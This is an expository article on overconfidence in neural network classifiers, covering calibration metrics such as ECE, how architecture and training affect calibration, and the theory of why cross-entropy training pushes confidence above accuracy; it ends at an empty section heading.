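# Overconfidence in Neural Networks and the Effect of Training Noise on Calibration

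## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. A neural network learns to do this from labelled examples and outputs a probability for every class, which people and other software then act on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network has low confidence about whether the road is clear. A medical system should likewise pass a diagnosis to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both arrangements fail if the network is overconfident, for example if it assigns a probability of 0.95 to answers that are right only 85% of the time.

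Some proposed remedies add random noise during training. Engineers first used noise to reduce overfitting, where a network fits the quirks of its training examples and so performs worse on new ones. It is less settled whether noise also brings confidence into line with accuracy. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Navigating Noise* that there was no consensus on which noise helps most or where to add it.

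### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For three classes with logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Here it predicts the first class, with a confidence of 0.936.

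The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so (14, 11, 10) gives the same probabilities as (4, 1, 0). Doubling the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) doesn't change the prediction but raises the confidence to 0.997. A network can therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate, just by scaling up its logits.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the probabilities fit the true labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the loss is 0.066 if the first class is the true one and 3.07 if the second is. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the answer is right. In this example, the margin is 3 if the first class is the true one and −3 if the second is.

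### Calibration, accuracy and refinement

A model is calibrated if its confidence can serve as a frequency. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is overconfident where the left side is smaller than p and underconfident where it is larger. The same model can be both, in different ranges of p. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, not of a single one. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that one answer is either right or wrong, so any confidence other than 0 or 1 leaves a gap between the confidence and the outcome.

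The formula defines top-label calibration, which covers only the class that the model predicts. With three or more classes, there are stricter conditions. Class-wise calibration requires the probability of each class, taken by itself, to match that class's frequency. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses the top-label version because it is more practical, though weaker, and Lane describes it as the most common form.

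Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and outputs a confidence of 0.60 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) make the same point in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* with a system that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input.

These models lack refinement. In the general sense, refinement is how much information a model's output carries about the true class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower sense, the separation in confidence between right and wrong answers. It measures this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.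 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A method can improve calibration while reducing refinement, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier whose "malignant" verdicts are right 70% of the time and whose "benign" verdicts are right 80% of the time. If every confidence is replaced with 0.7 or 0.8, according to the verdict, calibration looks good and accuracy doesn't change. But an obvious tumour and a borderline shadow that are both called malignant now get the same confidence, 0.7. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues observe that common calibration methods often reduce refinement, which is a reason to check how any noise that improves calibration affects this ranking.

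### The reliability diagram and ECE

Researchers cannot check the formula directly on real data, because confidence varies continuously and a test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence. The standard workaround is to sort predictions into confidence bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare accuracy with mean confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

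The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes that into account and reduces the picture to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|.

Here is the calculation for 100 predictions that fall into two bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
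| 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08, which here is the gap between the average confidence of 0.85 and the accuracy of 0.77 (77 of the 100 answers are right).

ECE discards the sign of each gap, so it cannot by itself show that a model is overconfident. If the accuracy in the lower bin were 0.75, the model would be underconfident there, but the ECE would still be 0.08. To identify overconfidence, one needs the diagram, or at least average confidence minus accuracy.

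ECE is also easy to lower. Subtracting 0.08 from every confidence in the table reduces it to 0.024 without changing any answer or the order of the predictions by confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data after training, is a more careful correction of this kind. Training noise may do something similar indirectly, and a lower ECE alone does not show whether the noise only lowered the model's confidence or helped it learn something better.

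### Losses that mix calibration with refinement

Two older measures score the probabilities as a whole. Negative log-likelihood is cross-entropy computed on test data. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability of each class and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), summed over classes. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the Brier score is 0.007 if the first class is true and 1.79 if the second is.

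Both are proper losses, meaning that on average they are lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build on the fact that each such loss splits exactly into a calibration error and a refinement error. The calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible correction of the outputs would remove, and the refinement error is what would remain. Sanders published the split for the Brier score in 1963, and Bröcker extended it to proper losses in general in 2009.

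A two-class problem with equally common classes illustrates the split. Model A always assigns probability 0.5 to each class. Model B has confidence 0.95 and is right 85% of the time, whichever class it picks.

- Model A has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.50, all of it refinement error.
- Model B has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.275, made up of 0.020 calibration error and 0.255 refinement error.

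The overconfident model is clearly the better one. Ferrer and Ramos conclude from cases like this that calibration metrics should not be used to choose between models, only to diagnose faults during development. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues had already explained in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) why a separate measure of calibration is useful: networks trained on a proper loss are often uncalibrated anyway.

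Ferrer and Ramos seem right when the goal is to choose a model to deploy. Diagnosing the effect of training noise, however, requires both kinds of metric, because noise may lower the negative log-likelihood by reducing overfitting without changing the confidence gap, or lower ECE while making the model less informative.

### Weaknesses of ECE

The choice of bins can determine the ECE. For example, a network might make 50 predictions at confidence 0.92, of which 49 are right, and 50 at confidence 0.98, of which 46 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 fall in the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With fifteen bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.06. Nixon and colleagues warn that overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel within a bin in this way. This matters in practice because networks mostly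 output high confidences, so the top one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the usual fix, which is to set the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions.

Small samples inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.8, the accuracy in that bin will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average through chance alone. ECE uses absolute gaps, so these differences don't cancel out across bins. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the average difference falls to about 0.01. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier, drew 200 predictions at a time, and repeated this a million times. Binned ECE with fifteen equal-width bins, the most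 popular setting, was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero.

The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones the measure should identify. It was smaller when each bin held the same number of predictions. The bias also affected the choice of method for correcting confidence. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three such methods for each of ten networks, and the choice agreed with their best estimate of the truth in three cases. Their own estimator, which uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, agreed in seven.

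ECE also covers only the predicted class, though a doctor may care about the second most likely disease too, and it pools all classes together. Nixon and colleagues corrected a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the same error computed class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. The measures also rank models differently. Over ten models of one design, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the average rank correlations between orderings ranged from about 0.43 to 0.62.

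Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. They prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never raises the error measured by ECE or any other calibration measure known before theirs. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can therefore score worse than one who ignores the inputs. Their own measure splits the predictions at a threshold between 0 and 1, sums the errors on each side, squares each sum, and averages the results over all thresholds. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

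Other recent work tries to estimate the calibration error itself without bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, describe a result that no estimator is reliable for every possible distribution of data, however large the sample. To compute their own measure, again for yes-or-no outcomes, they sort the predictions by probability, multiply each one's error (outcome minus probability) by its neighbour's, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average out to zero. If the model is consistently off in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. The expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

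*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a correction to one part of the test data and measures how much it improves the loss on the rest. A poor correction can only make the estimate too low on average, so the direction of the bias is known. On two-class tasks built to have a known calibration error, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while variants of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. Unlike plain ECE, the method also reports overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

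Binned ECE is still useful despite these problems. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked ECE and a kernel-based measure that needs no bins during training with several methods, and the two matched closely. Binning is very unlikely to explain a fall in ECE from 0.15 to 0.03 on 10,000 test images, though it might well explain a difference of 0.005 between two kinds of noise.

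### Where noise can enter training

Training noise is a random perturbation that somebody applies on purpose, as distinct from wrong labels already present in the data. Some methods leave the noise on after training and average the outputs of many noisy copies of the model. The averaging can change confidence on its own account, so it says little about what noisy training did to the weights. Ferianc and colleagues sort the methods by the place where the noise goes in:

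- **Labels:** label smoothing moves a small, fixed share of the target from the true class to all classes, and counts as noise by convention although nothing in it is random.
- **Inputs:** random crops, mirror images or random values added to the pixels; mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels, alters inputs and labels together.
- **Activations**, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer: dropout sets a random selection of them to zero.
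- **Weights**, the numbers that the network learns: small random values added at each step, or random connections switched off.
- **Gradients**, which determine how each training step changes the weights: random values added before the step.

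## Measurements of trained image classifiers

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true. Their main example compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. One is LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. The other is a 110-layer ResNet, which has shortcut connections that carry signals past groups of layers so that very deep networks can be trained.

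LeNet classified 55% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 0.049. The ResNet classified 72% correctly, but its ECE was 0.165. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.89. The ResNet still had the lower test cross-entropy, 1.50 against 1.66, so its probabilities were better overall.

### The size of the gap before correction

A model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. ECE divided by the error rate therefore shows roughly how close the overconfidence is to the maximum possible at that error rate. The ratio is 100% for a model that is certain of every answer. The table gives the ratio for networks that Guo and colleagues trained, before any correction of their confidence.

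| Dataset | Network and number of layers | Accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 | 84.4% | 0.030 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 | 93.8% | 0.046 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with stochastic depth, 110 | 94.4% | 0.041 | 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 | 55.1% | 0.049 | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 | 73.6% | 0.104 | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 | 72.2% | 0.165 | 59% |
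| CIFAR-100 | ResNet with stochastic depth, 110 | 75.1% | 0.127 | 51% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 | 77.7% | 0.055 | 25% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 | 77.4% | 0.063 | 28% |

The ResNet on CIFAR-10 had only a slightly higher ECE than LeNet. It made few errors, and it was more overconfident relative to its error rate than the same architecture on CIFAR-100.

The ImageNet ResNet's ECE is a third of the CIFAR-100 ResNet's, even though the ImageNet networks are deeper and only a little more accurate. One reason may be that ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, against 450 in this CIFAR-100 set-up, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. Guo and colleagues found that ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10 across their photograph and text datasets, so the well-known CIFAR-100 example is an extreme case.

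### Depth, width, normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. On CIFAR-100, they trained ResNets of different depths with 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer, and 14-layer ResNets of different widths. In both experiments ECE grew substantially with size, although larger networks can make fewer errors. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

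Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each small batch of training examples, similarly made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but noticeably worse calibrated. The result held at low and high learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

Weight decay is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Stronger decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, and calibration kept improving well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone therefore leaves it too weak for the best calibration. The same could be true of the strength of training noise.

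The sweeps are good evidence that these choices affect ECE in this set-up, but weaker evidence about why, and Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. More layers, more filters and less weight decay all make it easier for a network to fit its training set closely. The sweeps can't separate the effect of that closer fit from any effect specific to depth or width.

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut its learning rate tenfold at epoch 250, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Test error and test cross-entropy both dropped at once. Cross-entropy then climbed for the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse even as its classifications improved. This happened even though the network was trained with stochastic depth, a form of training noise.

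### Stochastic depth, an early noisy method

Stochastic depth skips a random selection of a ResNet's blocks at each training step. Testing uses the whole network, without averaging over noisy copies, so any change in calibration comes from the trained weights.

The ResNet with stochastic depth had a lower ECE than the plain one on both datasets: 0.127 against 0.165 on CIFAR-100, and 0.041 against 0.046 on CIFAR-10. Most of the difference came from higher accuracy. If both networks were overconfident in every bin, average confidence on CIFAR-100 was only about 0.9 percentage points lower with stochastic depth, while accuracy was 2.9 points higher. On CIFAR-10, under the same assumption, accuracy was 0.6 points higher and average confidence was no lower. This pattern looks more like reduced overfitting than a plain lowering of confidence.

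Test cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 supports this reading: it was 1.12 with stochastic depth and 1.50 without it. About half of that difference remained after Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both networks, so lower confidence alone can't explain the whole difference.

The comparison is at most suggestive because the two ResNets may differ in more than the skipped blocks. Guo and colleagues trained each network with the procedure from its original paper.

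### Later architectures and the effect of size

For *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a team at Google measured 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and on altered versions of it. They found no general trend of overconfidence growing steadily after 2017, which would be expected if larger networks were always more overconfident.

Three families of networks, the Vision Transformer (ViT), MLP-Mixer and BiT, were both accurate and well calibrated compared with earlier networks. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them with a design first built for language. MLP-Mixer uses neither that design nor convolutions, the sliding filters of older image networks. BiT is a ResNet. All three learn first from a large labelled collection (pretraining) and then from the target dataset (fine-tuning). One large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. Its ECE was therefore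 about 14% of its error rate, compared with 25% and 28% for the ImageNet networks of 2017. The Google team used 100 bins where Guo and colleagues used 15. Using more bins raises ECE if anything, so the binning probably doesn't explain the improvement.

The older finding that larger models are less well calibrated held only weakly. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE but clearly fewer errors. A smaller ViT, for example, had an ECE of 0.010 but an error rate of 19.4%. In one family, ResNeXt-WSL, larger models had both lower ECE and fewer errors. Under distribution shift, such as blurred or pixelated photographs, larger models were better calibrated in most families.

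Differences this small also depend on how they are measured. Among the BiT models, after temperature scaling, ECE rose with the error rate for some numbers of bins and fell with it for others. The differences may not matter much in practice either. The Google team compared two BiT models in a setting where a user can refer uncertain cases elsewhere for a fixed penalty. The larger model, whose error rate was 8 percentage points lower and whose ECE was 0.009 higher, had the lower total penalty at referral rates of up to 70%.

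The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the differences between families. For one BiT model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Longer pretraining of a larger BiT model cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Because neither size nor pretraining accounted for the differences, the team suggested that architecture was a major cause.

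That inference is open to doubt because families differ in training method as well as architecture. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident family in the study and also the only one trained with label smoothing.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) later found underconfidence in more models. It compared three older ImageNet models with three newer ones: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and the transformers BEiT and EVA. All three newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 0.77 if it was underconfident in every bin. An older ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

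The newer models' calibration then seemed to improve on harder data. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by the original procedure, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The Google team had already explained a similar pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which cancels some of the model's initial underconfidence. The model's confidence is therefore closer to its accuracy on harder images than on images like those it was trained on, but the lower ECE doesn't show that it recognises which images are difficult.

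Results differed again when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images (breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans). The convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets, whereas in the Google study the families without convolutions had been among the best. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, ECE and error rose together for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the behaviour on ImageNet came more from the training method, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, than from the architecture.

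They did not establish why the newer models were underconfident. The possible causes they list include architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and regularisation (methods for limiting overfitting). The last two cover much of what counts as training noise. Noise is therefore one plausible reason why some current models are underconfident, but these measurements can't separate its effect from those of the other candidates.

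Adjusting a vision model's probabilities after training can still improve them. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing this and included the unadjusted model in the ranking. In 20 vision experiments with more than two classes, the unadjusted model beat fewer than a fifth of the methods on Brier score, on average. On two-class tasks with classical models and tabular data, it beat about half. The ranking does not show the size or direction of the error. The study also reused stored predictions, including those of Hekler and colleagues, rather than collecting new ones.

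Training runs from October 2026 still show ordinary overconfidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages for five network designs, each trained three times with plain cross-entropy.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 0.034 | 76.8% | 0.092 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.8% | 0.033 | 78.2% | 0.090 |
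| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 95.8% | 0.025 | 79.6% | 0.054 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.7% | 0.029 | 76.1% | 0.084 |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.8% | 0.019 | 87.6% | 0.096 |

Doubling the depth of the ResNet from about 50 to 101 layers made almost no difference to ECE, unlike in the 2017 sweep. The ViT had the fewest errors on CIFAR-100 but the highest ECE, equal to 77% of its error rate. It had been pretrained on the standard ImageNet set, and Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it without weight decay. The ViT design was among the best calibrated in the Google study, so it can evidently become very overconfident under a different training procedure. This is evidence against architecture as the main cause of overconfidence.

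### When overconfidence appears

Xie and colleagues also tracked ECE during training. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest at epoch 60 of 200 and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally. The checkpoint (saved copy of the network) from epoch 40 had lower accuracy and higher ECE than those from epochs 60 and 200, so stopping as early as possible would not help.

Epoch 60 is also when the training schedule first cut the learning rate, to a fifth of its starting value. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, Xie and colleagues chose epoch 40 as the best early checkpoint, which was also when the first cut came. These runs alone can't show whether the later overconfidence came from more training or from the lower learning rate.

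Other training runs suggest that the schedule is not the whole explanation. Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 without any learning-rate schedule. Even so, its ECE was low only early in training, then worsened as confidence kept rising. The finished network classified 99.8% of its training images and 92.6% of the test images correctly, with an ECE of 0.059. Because it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on the test images exceeded its accuracy by the full ECE, which puts that confidence at about 98.5%. This is much closer to its training accuracy than to its test accuracy.

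Kallel and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10N, which replaces the CIFAR-10 training labels with labels from human annotators. Combining several annotators' answers leaves 9.03% of the labels wrong, while deliberately selecting bad answers leaves 40.21% wrong. The supervised network's calibration worsened as the share of wrong labels grew. Some of this may reflect lower accuracy, since a network that makes more test errors has more predictions on which its confidence can be too high.

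Label noise applied on purpose does not necessarily harm calibration. The wrong labels in CIFAR-10N stay the same in every epoch, so a network can memorise them and predict them with high confidence. Noise added during training can instead change at every step, leaving no fixed wrong labels to memorise.

Overconfidence late in training is also avoidable. Kallel and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a network that revises its probabilities over a series of steps and receives a reward whenever the log of the true class's probability rises. Early in training, this network was severely underconfident, with an ECE above 0.6, because its accuracy rose faster than its confidence. Its ECE then fell to 0.035 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the supervised network's. Two other networks with the same step-by-step design but ordinary supervised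 training had an ECE of 0.059, so the repeated steps alone don't explain the improvement. However, the reinforcement-learning network trained for 2,000 epochs, while the others trained for 300.

To see which images the late rise in confidence affects, Xie and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images into an easy group, which the network was confident about at epoch 60, and an uncertain group. Confidence on the easy group stayed high throughout. Under ordinary training, confidence on the uncertain group kept rising until it was close to that of the easy group, erasing most of the distinction the network had learned between them.

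They then tried to preserve the distinction by adding two penalties that pull a network towards the predictions and internal features of an earlier checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE from 0.092 to 0.013 and raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.7%. With a late checkpoint, the same penalties left ECE at 0.062. Only the checkpoint changes in this comparison, so it is better evidence about cause than the training curves are. It indicates that the early network's probabilities contain something that helps calibration.

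Part of the benefit could still come from lower confidence overall, since an early network's predictions are less confident for many images. Label smoothing treats all images alike, and it left ECE at 0.040 in the same CIFAR-100 experiments. This suggests that it helps to know which images should get less confidence, though Xie and colleagues tried label smoothing at only one strength.

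## Theory: why training pushes confidence past accuracy

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so a network that minimised it over the full data distribution would be calibrated. Networks trained with it are still often overconfident.

Training minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples. Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators would call a blurred photograph a cat and 30 would call it a dog. If the training set held all 100 labelled copies, a probability of 0.7 for "cat" would minimise the loss. Usually it holds one copy with one label, so the loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1. A network flexible enough to fit each photograph separately therefore lowers its training loss by becoming certain of every label, including those that were partly due to chance.

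### Why margins keep growing

No finite logits give a probability of exactly 1, so the network can approach the minimum but never reach it. For one example with true class y and logits z,

loss = log(1 + sum over other classes j of e^−(z_y − z_j)).

If the network classifies the example correctly, every difference z_y − z_j is positive. Multiplying all logits by a constant above 1 enlarges these differences and shrinks every term in the sum. So once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss. Multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by the constant scales the logits this way without changing any predicted class on training or test data.

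Suppose a network gives every photograph the same logits. All the training photographs belong to the first class, but only 90% of the test photographs do. The other 10% belong to the second class.

| Logits | Training loss | Confidence | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.066 | 0.936 | 90% | 0.37 |
| (8, 2, 0) | 0.003 | 0.997 | 90% | 0.60 |
| (16, 4, 0) | 0.000006 | 0.999994 | 90% | 1.20 |

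Training loss falls from row to row, but test loss rises because each wrong answer adds more to the loss as confidence grows. The gap between confidence and accuracy widens from 0.036 to 0.10, which is the error rate and the largest the gap can be.

Margins grow more slowly as they get larger. In a two-class problem, the loss falls by about 1/(1 + e^m) per unit of margin m, which is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. But a larger margin always lowers the loss, and Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear model can separate the training classes without error, gradient descent drives its margins to infinity. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, so a network's final margins depend on how long it trained and on anything that limits their growth, such as weight decay or some kinds of noise.

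A loss with a finite target for the logits has the opposite effect. Morosini and colleagues used squared error to train networks toward a logit of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, a network that hits this target exactly has a confidence of e/(e + 9), or about 0.23, however accurate it is. The trained networks were severely underconfident. This is good evidence that cross-entropy, rather than neural networks as such, causes unlimited margin growth.

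### The gap between training and test calibration

If overconfidence comes from fitting the training labels too well, it should show up on test data and not on training data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, examined this by splitting the error in two:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

They found that training ECE stayed close to zero in almost every setting, even while a network still made many training errors. Nearly all of the test ECE therefore came from the last term, which they call the calibration generalisation gap. That gap was never larger than the difference between test error and training error.

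Their main example is a small Vision Transformer trained to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although the test error was above 20%. Then the network began to fit its training images much better than new ones. Training ECE fell to zero, and test ECE rose towards the test error. Networks that received new images in every epoch, and so had no repeated images to memorise, kept a test ECE of about 0.05 or less over a wide range of test errors.

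These two observations are empirical, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither holds universally. They trained with plain cross-entropy and without data augmentation. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) contains a related proof for two-class problems: if a model behaves similarly on training and test data in a strong enough sense, its binned calibration error is also similar on both.

The gap between training and test error is also only an upper bound on overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues measured a higher ECE for the pretrained ViT than for the Wide-ResNet, even though the ViT made fewer test errors. If both networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, the Wide-ResNet had the larger gap but was better calibrated. Training noise often narrows the gap, which lowers the maximum possible overconfidence but doesn't determine the actual amount.

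### Overconfidence without an oversized network

A network can be overconfident without memorising its training set. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved this for logistic regression, which is in effect a two-class network with a single layer. It computes a weighted sum z of the input features and turns it into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

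Their assumptions are favourable to the model:

- The labels really do come from a logistic model with some true weight vector.
- The features are independent and normally distributed.
- The fit uses no weight decay or other regularisation.
- The number of features d and the number of examples n both grow without limit, with d/n fixed at a small value.

Under these conditions, the fitted model is overconfident at every probability p between 0.5 and 1. The gap between p and the true frequency is approximately C × d/n, so doubling the data roughly halves it. C is a positive number that depends on p and on the length of the true weight vector.

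Estimation error creates the gap between confidence and accuracy in two ways. First, with limited data, the fitted weight vector is too long and points in a slightly wrong direction, so the true weighted sum behind a confident prediction is, on average, less extreme than the fitted one. Second, the true sum varies around that average. Because σ flattens out for positive sums, a true sum below the average lowers the probability more than one equally far above the average raises it.

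The effect is small when data are plentiful. For a true weight vector of length 1, the formula gives a gap of about 1.5 × d/n at p = 0.8. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, predictions made with probability 0.8 come true about 78.5% of the time.

Bai and colleagues simulated this case with 100 features and d/n between 0.01 and 0.25. The model was overconfident throughout, and the theoretical curves nearly matched the simulated ones. They also fitted logistic regression to the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. The fitted model was overconfident on the true labels and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, so a wrong choice of model wasn't the cause.

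Overconfidence isn't inevitable even here. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for σ that curves upwards for small positive sums and produced slight underconfidence for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. They also point out that penalising large weights generally reduces the calibration error, provided the penalty doesn't turn the weight vector too far from the right direction. The best penalty for calibration may differ from the best for accuracy, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues saw with weight decay.

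*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) extended this line of work. Morosini and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that, in high dimensions, estimation noise and the way margins concentrate can make predicted probabilities systematically wrong even if the model has the right form.

It is unclear how much of a deep network's overconfidence has this origin, because deep networks usually have more weights than training examples and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem does rule out the idea that shrinking a network until it can't memorise its training data would be enough to calibrate it.

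### Confidence far from the training data

A network's architecture alone can also make it overconfident on inputs unlike anything in the training set. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

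Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number. The scaled input eventually enters a region where the network is linear and never leaves it. In that region, the logits change linearly with the multiplier, at different rates for different classes, so the largest logit's lead over the others grows without limit. The proof assumes that no region gives two classes exactly the same weights.

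Temperature scaling can't prevent this. If two logits move apart by 1 for each unit of distance, confidence is 0.95 at distance 3 and 0.99995 at distance 10. Dividing the logits by 2 only means that confidence reaches those values at distances 6 and 20 instead. Networks built from radial basis functions avoid the problem because their features fade with distance from the training points. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks' probabilities become nearly equal across classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to add an extra class whose probability dominates far from the training data.

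The theorem explains little of the overconfidence in the usual benchmarks. It doesn't depend on training, since even a network with random weights meets its condition. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so nobody can scale a photograph up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. High confidence on meaningless images is still a practical problem. To reduce it, they filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on them. This lowered confidence on noise images, but the network could still be highly confident on images close to them. To prevent this, they also searched around each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and trained it to be less confident there.

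### Calibration and sharpness during training

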